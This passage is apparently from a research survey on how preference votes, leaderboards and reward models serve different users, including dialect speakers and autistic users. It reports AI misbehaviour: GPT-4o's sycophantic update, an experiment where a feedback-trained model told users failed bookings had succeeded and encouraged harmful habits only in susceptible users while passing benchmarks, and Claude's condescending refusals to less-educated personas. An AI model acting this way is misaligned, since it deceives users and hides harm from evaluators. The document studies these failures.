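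On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465, so voters liked them about equally. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. This 105-point gap implies that Opus would win about 65% of comparisons with Grok on expert prompts. A specialist who chose a model by its general score would have had no reason to pick Opus over Grok.

Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts. "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, gained a median of 15 points, while the rest lost a median of 9. Thinking can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without it and only 52 with it.

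These gains and losses compare scores from two separate lists. A Bradley-Terry fit determines only the gaps between scores within a list, so the figure of 85 depends on how LMArena aligned the two lists. Opus's move from 5 points behind Grok to 105 ahead doesn't depend on that alignment.

LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how a language model, DeepSeek-V3, tags prompts as expert if they show a specialist's reasoning and framing. The model isn't given the answers, and the tagging doesn't include a check of who wrote the prompt. About 5.5% of prompts get the tag. LMArena expects these tags to be noisier and less strict than those of human experts. One of its published examples is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, which a student might well write. An Arena help page attributes these prompts to "expert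 contributors", but the tagging method can't establish that experts wrote them.

The comparison therefore changes both the prompts and the voters. People who write specialist prompts may want different things from an answer or be better at spotting mistakes. Difficult prompts may also expose weaknesses in a model that any voter would notice. LMArena attributes the result to experts' higher standards, but its data can't separate these explanations.

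The scores are also more spread out on expert prompts, where the top 30 models covered a range of 84 points, against an average of 56 in random samples of all prompts with the same number of votes. Voters could produce this wider spread by favoring the stronger model more consistently, but that would widen every gap in the same proportion, so it could not alone move Opus from behind Grok to well ahead of it. Either the voters' tastes or the relative quality of the answers must have changed.

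The smaller shifts are less reliable. On the first Expert leaderboard, from November 2025, the margins of error for the top 30 models ranged from ±12 to ±36 points. A gap of 105 points is well outside that range, but a single model's gain or loss of 15 points may be noise.

Both models are now old, and by 22 November 2026 Opus 4.5 had dropped to 54th and Grok 4.1 to 69th of the 427 models in the overall text ranking of Arena (2026), which was based on 9.2 million votes. The order at the top still depends on the kind of prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led overall, with Claude Fable 5.2 in eighth place, 25 points behind. On creative-writing prompts, which are ranked separately, Fable 5.2 came first, 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. This reversal is much smaller than the one between Opus and Grok, since a 7-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

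### Educated voters and long answers

Scale AI, one of the two companies OpenAI used to find InstructGPT's raters, runs a competing leaderboard called Showdown. Scale sells human judgements to AI developers, so it profits if they conclude they need them from particular kinds of people. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people chat with a model of their choice in Scale's own app. The app sometimes offers them two answers to their latest message, one from that model and one from a rival, without naming either. They can pick a winner, call both good or both bad, or skip the comparison before they see the answers.

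In the report, 56.6% of users are in the professional and graduate categories, which mostly require a completed degree. The report's own definitions don't support its claim that 88.6% have a college degree, because that total also includes the 32.0% in a category for people currently enrolled at a college or university. By either figure, these voters have far more education than the general public.

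Voters still tended to choose longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are extreme differences in length. The figures don't prove that voters liked length for its own sake, since a longer answer may cover more of the question or come from a better model.

To separate length from quality, Scale uses style control, which adds terms for presentation to the Bradley-Terry model:

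P(model 1 beats model 2) = σ(s₁ − s₂ + γ₁ΔL + γ₂ΔF + γ₃ΔT)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two models' strengths. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, ΔF the difference in the amount of formatting, such as headings and lists, and ΔT the difference in loading time. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and the three weights γ together, so wins that the length or layout of a model's answers would predict don't raise its estimated strength.

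Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes 2,000 tokens more. Excluding ties, the percentages above imply that the wordier model would win 77% of the time, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit would rate it about 210 Elo points higher. Style control can estimate how much length affects votes from comparisons among all the other models, and would then rate these two equally. In Scale's data, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

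Arena uses style control too, and has extended it to emotional tone. The comparison of Opus and Grok included style control, so differences in length and formatting probably don't explain the reversal. But style may matter most to a user with unusual needs. If specialists prefer short answers, a style-controlled ranking gives a concise model no credit for them. The method also estimates one weight for length across all voters, so it can't represent both a majority that likes long answers and a minority that finds them a burden. And it corrects only the ranking, so a developer who trains a reward model on the same votes without a similar correction will still teach it to favour length.

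### Why a degree is not expertise in the subject

Well-educated voters are experts on only a few of the questions they ask. A lawyer with a rash, for example, reads a dermatology answer much as any other patient would. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, college-educated lay judges disagreed sharply with trained writers about the quality of prose. Showdown's prompts are also mostly everyday ones. Only 12.4% concern coding, and Scale rated most prompts as answerable with a high school or undergraduate education.

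Scale has since examined votes by profession in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The voters were Scale's own contributors, who get free access to the models. The researchers took each person's latest job title from their résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 professions. They analysed 583,043 ordinary prompts and 108,176 prompts from side-by-side comparisons.

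Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of the health questions, and legal professionals wrote under 4% of the legal ones. A ranking based on all medical prompts would therefore mainly reflect the preferences of patients and other laypeople. This may help explain why GPT-4o ranked well on medical prompts in Arena but lower on expert ones, though Arena's visitors are a different group from the people who wrote these questions.

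The professionals' questions were harder and covered different subjects. Scale's classifier rated as highly difficult 61.2% of the questions medical professionals asked in their own field and 50.7% of those legal professionals asked in theirs. Clinicians wrote about 24% of the questions on surgery but under 3% of those on sleep and fatigue. An assistant trained on all health votes would learn far more about explaining fatigue to the public than about helping surgeons plan operations.

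Gu and colleagues also tested whether profession predicts which model a person prefers after accounting for style and prompt topic. Adding profession improved the fit by 304.65 on the test statistic. If profession made no difference, the improvement would average 209 and would be this large less than once in a thousand tries. The test shows that some difference exists but doesn't measure how large it is. It could be small, since a sample of this size can detect quite small effects.

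In 32,535 comparisons about coding, software engineers rated all four models in the Claude 4.5 family higher than people in other professions did. This is closer to a fair test than Arena's, because it identifies voters by job title and every prompt is about code. But engineers and other people ask different questions even within one field. Technology professionals asked half the questions about running large-scale infrastructure, compared with 19% of those about building and training AI models. To isolate the effect of profession, Scale would have to show engineers and other users the same answers to the same prompts, as MultiPref did with experts and crowd raters.

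When Scale compared Claude models with and without extended thinking on Showdown, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too uncommon to affect the overall ranking, so that ranking would poorly serve a user who asks mainly difficult questions, even if their tastes were typical.

### Who votes and who stays silent

Arena's voters are a self-selected group. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes them as a large community of model enthusiasts. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. Variants of the question "How many r's are in strawberry?", which people ask to test a model rather than to learn the answer, appeared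 205 times.

Some votes carry little information about quality. More than 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". The answers to these often hardly differed, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. Jung and colleagues read the choices on greetings as arbitrary. Some voters may have preferred a warmer greeting, but either way their votes count as much as votes on difficult technical questions.

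Self-selection can change which answer wins. In the earlier 80/20 example, answer B, the minority's strong favourite, wins 52.6% of comparisons at a choice sharpness of 1. If minority users vote only a quarter as often as everyone else, perhaps because they find the assistant frustrating and use it less, they supply about 6% of the votes and B's share falls to 49%. The reward model would then rank A first, although nobody's preferences had changed, and collecting more votes from the same people would not correct this.

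Showdown limits each person to one account, and 95.3% of its votes come from users who cast fewer than 20. A few enthusiasts therefore don't dominate the results, but the votes still come only from people who use the app and agree to compare answers. Neither dataset includes votes from people who tried an assistant once, couldn't follow its replies and left.

Developers can also fit their models to the voters without training on any votes. If a developer tries many variants and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects for whatever these voters happen to like. Willison gives bulleted lists as an example. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper he discusses, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before it released Llama 4. Some of that paper's authors had entered competing models on the site.

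### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

Even a perfectly representative set of users can approve of answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

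OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but can favour agreeable answers.

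Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who were experienced model designers and knew OpenAI's behaviour guidelines well, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

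The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

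The episode is good evidence that positive user ratings can accompany worse behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs signal, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change. The company says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Its account also doesn't divide users into groups, so we can't tell from it whether the flattery harmed some users more than others.

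### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated what can happen when only some users reward harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation: users described a personal problem as if to a therapist, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to take up a harmful habit, or asked about politics. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the openings of about 128,000 conversations.

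Language models also simulated the users and generated the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers to compare. They repeated the rounds until user satisfaction stopped rising.

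When all the simulated users could be won over by harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to rate the model lower when it reported the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, so they divided the users into two groups. Most had background descriptions that suggested independence, and they gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest seemed gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they gave good ratings when it encouraged what they already wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Even when this second group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else properly. It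 did so even without an explicit statement that these users were gullible, because it could distinguish the groups by other differences in their descriptions.

The formula for the optimum in the discussion of the KL penalty helps to explain why so small a group was enough. The best distribution of answers to a prompt depends on the rewards for that prompt, not on how many people send it. If the prompt contains a clue about the user, training can produce one kind of behaviour for 2% of users and another for the rest. Learning is slower for a small group because it supplies fewer training examples, but the optimum is the same. Unlike the reward model in the Pell Grant example, which failed low-income students because it couldn't identify them, this model could identify the susceptible users. They lost out because their approval was a poor guide to their interests.

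The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because benchmark questions lack the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. The behaviour would also be hard to spot by reading conversations, since a random sample of 100 therapy conversations would include, on average, only two with susceptible users.

The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding general safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of travelling.

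The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce this pattern, but not how often it happens in real products. No real people took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful advice. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. Targeting is harder with paid raters, because the assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can learn much more about a live user from their messages. Sycophancy that draws on stored user profiles is a related risk.

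### What a fraction of a percent means

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of a crisis. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, notes that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The last column below shows how many users with these signs a developer should expect in a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users.

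| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of people | Expected in a trial of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 15 |

The Australian Psychological Society reports the same numbers for the first two rows. One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap, and the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people a week.

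Averages can easily hide harm to groups of this size. Suppose an update makes answers worthless to 0.15% of users, reducing their utility from 1 to 0. Average utility would fall by 0.0015, and a gain of just over 0.0015 for each of the other users would cancel the loss. If they gained slightly more than that, an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users, would show a tiny improvement.

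The estimates are uncertain. OpenAI says that they may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. With 800 million users, a detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 each week would produce 400,000 false alarms, compared with the 560,000 people in the first row. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group that large would include people in crisis.

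For these users, OpenAI turned to more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. In reviews of more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated model met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the GPT-5 version released that August. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so 27% isn't the August version's success rate in ordinary use.

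The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters, so their judgement is not a precise standard either. But they were assessing whether an answer was safe for the person, which a thumbs-up from someone in a crisis can't establish.

Even in much less serious cases, users can approve of a response that doesn't benefit them later. The simulated traveller gives a good rating when told that the ticket is booked, and would learn the truth only at the airport. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with mistakes that users eventually discover. It may not help people who are too attached to the chatbot, since they could remain satisfied for months while withdrawing from friends and family. Finding out whether they were better off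 would require following their lives outside the chat.

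## Studies of users who communicate in uncommon ways

Records of votes and thumbs-up clicks rarely include whether the voter is autistic, speaks a dialect or learned English as a second language. To study how chat assistants serve these people, researchers either interview them or imitate them by sending a model the same request with a different biography or in a different kind of English. Interviews show what people want but usually include few participants, while imitation provides thousands of test cases but no real users to report whether an answer helped.

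### What autistic users value

Autistic participants in studies often like chat assistants. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Jang and co-authors on autistic people who used language models for help with communication at work. These workers preferred the models to human colleagues because they found them more convenient, neutral and private. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the same research also found the models courteous and clear.

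Most of these reasons for preferring an assistant to a colleague would apply even if the assistant's answers suited autistic readers badly. A colleague may be busy, or may think less of someone who asks what a manager's email meant, and an assistant has neither drawback. To learn whether preference training serves autistic workers well, researchers would have to ask them to choose between two assistants rather than between an assistant and a colleague.

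In the studies Haroon and colleagues review, many autistic people prefer direct, literal conversation with few social cues. They might find an assistant tiring if it learned from other people's choices to open with sympathy and soften its criticism. But this is an inference from how people talk to one another, and autistic people vary.

### How models write about autism

Two audits from 2026 examine how models portray autistic people. In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to rewrite 2,120 sentences from a Reddit dataset on hostility towards autistic people. The models rewrote each sentence twice, once as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and once as a neurotypical (non-autistic) person addressing other neurotypical people. Across 13,274 valid pairs from seven models,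 the autistic versions kept slightly fewer of the original words (a gap of 0.019 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap), but the two versions preserved the meaning equally well.

Some models failed more visibly on the autistic version. Mistral NeMo printed only a heading, while Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B described the task instead of doing it. The prompts told the models to save their work in a spreadsheet, which may explain some of the stray text.

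Rizvi and colleagues blame safety and preference training for these failures, but they never compare a model before and after that training. The models they compare differ in size and maker as well as training. One of their examples points to missing knowledge instead. A Reddit user had asked whether "autism speak" used to be good. Two autistic annotators recognised this as a reference to the organisation Autism Speaks, but a Mistral model interpreted it as a question about how autistic people talk.

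Park and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play four people working on a group task, and told it that one of them was autistic. After each of 120 simulated conversations, they asked every character a fixed set of questions. The model tended to describe the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating that person. The researchers would prefer models to reflect the "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and that both have to adapt. Their result concerns what the model assumes when it is told that someone is autistic, so an autistic person who asks for help with a spreadsheet without mentioning autism may never encounter these assumptions.

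### Changing only the user's biography

A language model can answer the same question differently depending on how the user is described. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short descriptions of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and on TruthfulQA's 817 questions about popular misconceptions.

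All three models answered fewer TruthfulQA questions correctly when the user had little schooling or was not a native English speaker. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Results on the science questions were less consistent. Claude did worse for users with little schooling, while GPT-4's small drops could have been due to chance.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 44% of the time. It told one that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

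These results describe older models, since all three date from 2024 or earlier. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge may be caricatures. The researchers suspect that preference training contributed to the results, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They tested only finished models, so they can't show whether it did.

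In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stating an identity with signalling it through dialect. They asked two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia on subjects such as politics and religion. In some requests, the user claimed to be Black, white or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English.

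Gemma failed to complete the sentence much more often for users who said they were Black than for users who wrote in African American English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. That seems too strong, because nearly all of the failures were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, and Qwen had none. Plain requests in standard English with no biography also drew few evasions, so the biography probably mattered more than the dialect. Because the sentence to complete was always in standard English, the experiment doesn't test how well either model understands dialect.

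### Changing only the user's English

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tests models' understanding with about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard English and African American English. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the dialect versions, so it made about a third more mistakes on the dialect versions. Yang tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and overall accuracy was lower for the dialect in all sixteen cases, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

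Anyone who asks for the answer to a sum wants the right one, so differences in taste do not explain this loss. The loss is also modest, since a speaker of African American English would still do better with GPT-5.5 than a speaker of standard English would with Llama 3 70B, which solved 73.7% of the standard versions.

The evidence on second-language English comes from writing tasks, which seldom have one right answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real users' Chinese requests into English at several levels of skill, scored from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing, such as vocabulary, organisation and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They sent 5,000 of these translations to 34 open models, and another model rated the replies from 1 to 5.

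Each additional point on one aspect of the request was associated with a reply rating 0.04 to 0.14 higher. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale on one aspect would therefore be 0.12 to 0.42. For comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 higher. These small differences could add up for a user whose requests are weak in several aspects.

The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but their writing tended to have weaker organisation and vocabulary when the request did. This is unwelcome for someone who wants help with an important email because their English is limited.

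Part of this effect may have causes other than a penalty for writing in a second language. Content, which includes how fully the writer develops their ideas, was one of the aspects with the largest effect, and a less detailed request gives any reader less to work with. The rating model could also see a good translation of the original request, but the answering models could not. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with closely matched meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies, though better vocabulary and mechanics still helped. The rating model's scores also correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

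A lower-quality answer can still be a large improvement on what the user could do alone. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compared two cohorts of students writing in English as a foreign language, one that used early language models and one that used more advanced ones. The advanced models helped the weakest students most. In the lower-ranking groups, average scores were often nearly double those of similar students who used the older models. The study compared generations of models, so it doesn't show whether native speakers gained more or less.

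### Separating the possible causes

None of these experiments shows that raters' preferences caused the poor fit, because several influences shape a finished model and each would need a separate controlled test.

| Possible cause | What a test would vary, with everything else fixed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The text from which the base model learns |
| Written guidelines | The instructions that raters and writers of sample answers follow |
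| Raters' choices | The people who choose, given the same answers and guidelines |
| The product's default prompt | The hidden instructions that accompany each conversation |

Every test except the last would require developers to train a model more than once. A substitute that takes less computing is to test saved copies of one model from each stage of training, as Karouzos and colleagues did to measure variety.

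Such a comparison should focus on how the gap between groups changes. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in standard English and 55% in a dialect before preference training, and 80% and 70% afterwards. Preference training has then raised accuracy for dialect speakers by 15 points, but it has also doubled the gap from 5 points to 10. If the gap had already been 10 points before preference training, the cause would lie earlier, in the pretraining text or in the sample answers used for supervised fine-tuning.

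Even if a gap appears during preference training, that does not show that the raters caused it. Guidelines influence their choices, as when InstructGPT's raters learned to reward hedging, and in many open datasets language models made some of the choices. Copies of a model saved at different stages of training are also hard to compare fairly. A base model may not follow instructions at all, so it could fail a rewriting task like that of Rizvi and colleagues for reasons unrelated to autism.

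### What changes at each stage of training

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, studied at which stage of model training disparities between dialects arise. They cite a 2024 study by Ryan and co-authors, which found that preference tuning creates such disparities. They followed ten open models through every published stage, using 287 requests in standard English and several other varieties. One request in African American English mentions "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", where standard English has "keeps".

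Their main measure, the convergence ratio, compares the model's replies to the two versions of a request:

convergence ratio = difference in dialect features between the replies / difference in dialect features between the requests

A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the model writes the same way to everyone. Phrases the reply copies from the request don't count.

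For British spelling, the ratio in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.058 after preference training with DPO. It was 0.060 after the final stage, which rewards checkable answers. Preference training therefore accounts for about half of the decline. It reduced matching of British spelling in nine of the ten models and matching of informal style in all ten.

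With African American English, by contrast, preference training had almost nothing left to remove. The base model hardly matched the variety to begin with, at a ratio of 0.022, and supervised fine-tuning had already brought that ratio close to zero. The model could still write in the variety after preference training, however. When asked to reply in the user's variety, it used features of African American English at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

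A ratio near zero can't fall much further, so it could hide a stage of training that pushes against a dialect. Kou and colleagues therefore also measured how each stage changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one that matches the user's variety and one in standard English. For a request x and a reply y, the change is

c(x, y) = [log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x)] / length of y

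and the "matching bonus" is

[c(dialect request, matching reply) − c(dialect request, standard reply)] − [c(standard request, matching reply) − c(standard request, standard reply)]

The second half removes any shift toward or away from the dialect that occurs regardless of who is asking. A negative result means that training made the model less likely to match dialect speakers in particular.

For African American English, DPO produced a negative bonus in nine of the ten models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 it was −0.018 per token, which would compound to a factor of about six over a 100-token reply. For British and Australian spelling, the bonus was mostly not negative. After adjustment for each reply's length and how probable it was beforehand, DPO favoured matching those spellings over matching African American English or Singlish in all ten models.

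This does not prove that raters look down on dialects. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast, and the base models already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones. The comparison sets spelling against grammar and vocabulary, which may be harder to match. Kou and colleagues chose this analysis after registering their plans, and their registered test gave a clear result in only two models. Raters would have had few chances to judge dialect replies, since software found dialect features in under 1% of the preference prompts it checked. A general preference for polished prose, learned from ordinary requests, could have the same effect.

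Pretraining may also play a role. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Yang found that nine base models all had more trouble predicting it than standard English with the same meaning, with each token about 1.75 times less probable on average. This may contribute to the extra reasoning mistakes, but Yang trained no models and so can't show at which stage those mistakes arise. Kou and colleagues' results concern the style of replies, so they don't settle that question either.

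### Whether reward models penalise dialect

Direct tests of reward models seem to conflict. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after the standard and the dialect version of a question. Eight gave it different average scores for the two versions, but the differences were small and changed direction between subjects. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports a consistent bias toward standard English. Reward models generally scored replies in standard English higher than replies in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English.

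The two studies measured different things, and only the second comparison is relevant to training. Training depends on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt, so lowering all the scores for a dialect prompt equally would have no effect. But scoring a reply in dialect lower than one in standard English pushes the assistant towards answering everyone in standard English.

AI judges could introduce a similar bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models gave text in standard English higher scores for positive traits than text in African American English, and lower scores for negative ones. The bias grew when the models saw both dialects together. Preference data usually comes from side-by-side comparisons too, but the models in this study rated traits rather than choosing the more helpful answer.

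### Whether an assistant should reply in the user's own variety

Users may not mind if preference training does discourage dialect replies. But in *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue that an assistant could be easier to use if it adjusted its speech towards the user's, as people often do with each other. They cite research in which people processed a second language more slowly than native speakers did. They also worry that if assistants don't adapt, users may gradually adopt the assistant's style and lose some variety in how they write.

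An assistant can adapt to users without copying how they write. A second-language speaker may want short sentences and common words, but is unlikely to want a cover letter as poorly organised as their request for it. *DialectLLM* (2026) asked native speakers of several varieties of English, including Indian and Australian, which of two dialect replies better represented how a model should respond to them. They preferred the reply written in a style meant for assistants about 81% of the time, and the one that imitated how users write about 4% of the time. Annotators of Indian English praised the assistant-style replies for their clear grammar and lack of filler words. Both replies were in dialect, so the result doesn't show that people want dialect replies.

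The main risk of mirroring is caricature. Kou and colleagues cite earlier research by Fleisig and co-authors in which models gave more stereotyping responses when told to imitate a user's dialect. People outside a group may not notice when it is caricatured. Haroon and colleagues built a chat partner that communicated in the direct, literal way common among autistic people, and most of the 12 neurotypical volunteers who talked to it thought it portrayed autism accurately. An advisory board of autistic people had helped to design the chat partner, but the volunteers might have accepted a worse portrayal just as readily. If most raters don't speak a dialect, their approval of an imitation is weak evidence that its speakers would approve.

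It is also hard to train a model to mirror users' dialect by the right amount. Kou and colleagues retrained a small version of OLMo 2 with extra preference pairs in which a dialect reply was ranked above a standard one. Adding up to 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference on the dialect features held back for testing. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model began to mirror users, but it also wrote dialect to people who had used standard English. The researchers then designed a balanced set in which some pairs rewarded matching the user, some penalised using more dialect than the user did, and some penalised using dialect with speakers of standard English.

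| Added preference pairs | African American English in replies, relative to the user's rate | Singlish in replies, relative to the user's rate | Dialect features per 100 words in replies to standard-English users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard replies only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Dialect reply always wins | 0.18 | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Balanced set | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The balanced set stopped the model from imposing dialect on other users and from exaggerating Singlish, but the model still matched African American English only weakly. The balanced set failed three of the five criteria the researchers had chosen in advance, and it had little effect on a larger model, Qwen3 8B.

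Some commercial chatbots already mirror some dialects more than others. Five that Kou and colleagues tested had convergence ratios of 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin, but no more than 0.009 for African American English. The researchers don't know why, and they think speakers of each variety should decide whether a model replies in it. They cite a study by Sandoval and co-authors in which Black American participants wanted the choice. The model trained on the balanced pairs did not fully follow such a choice. When a user wrote in dialect and added "Please answer in Standard English", its replies still contained 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, while replies from the model trained without dialect pairs contained none.

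## Methods that fit the reward to a group or a single user

Developers who record which choices came from the same person don't have to pool everyone's choices into one reward. Some methods use that record to protect groups that a pooled reward serves badly, while still training one assistant for everybody. Others make the reward depend on the user.

### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

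*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a pooled reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the choices and picks answer A 90% of the time, while everyone else picks it 20% of the time. The pooled model predicts 27%, which is 7 percentage points too high for the majority and 63 too low for the minority.

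They prove a general version of this. If η is a group's share of the data, the distance between the pooled reward's parameters and the group's own is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here ε is the margin by which the group's preferences are further from those of some reference group than any other group's are, and D is the maximum size of the features. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. A second theorem converts this distance into reward lost after optimisation. The last step of its proof leaves out a square, so the guaranteed loss is smaller than the published formula gives, but it still grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive.

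The proposed method first has to find the groups. The developer decides how many there are and starts with one reward model for each. Every person goes to the model that makes their recorded choices most probable, and the developer then refits each model to the people assigned to it. These two steps repeat until the groups settle. Training then aims for

max over π of [min over groups g of expected reward_g] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

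In each round, the algorithm finds the group whose expected reward is currently lowest and takes a training step to raise it.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on users simulated by GPT-4. In one test, some users wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and others wanted answers only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The win rates below are against the model before preference training.

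| Training | Reward accuracy, school-level users | Reward accuracy, doctoral-level users | Win rate, school-level users | Win rate, doctoral-level users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, users mixed 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, mixed 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, mixed 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

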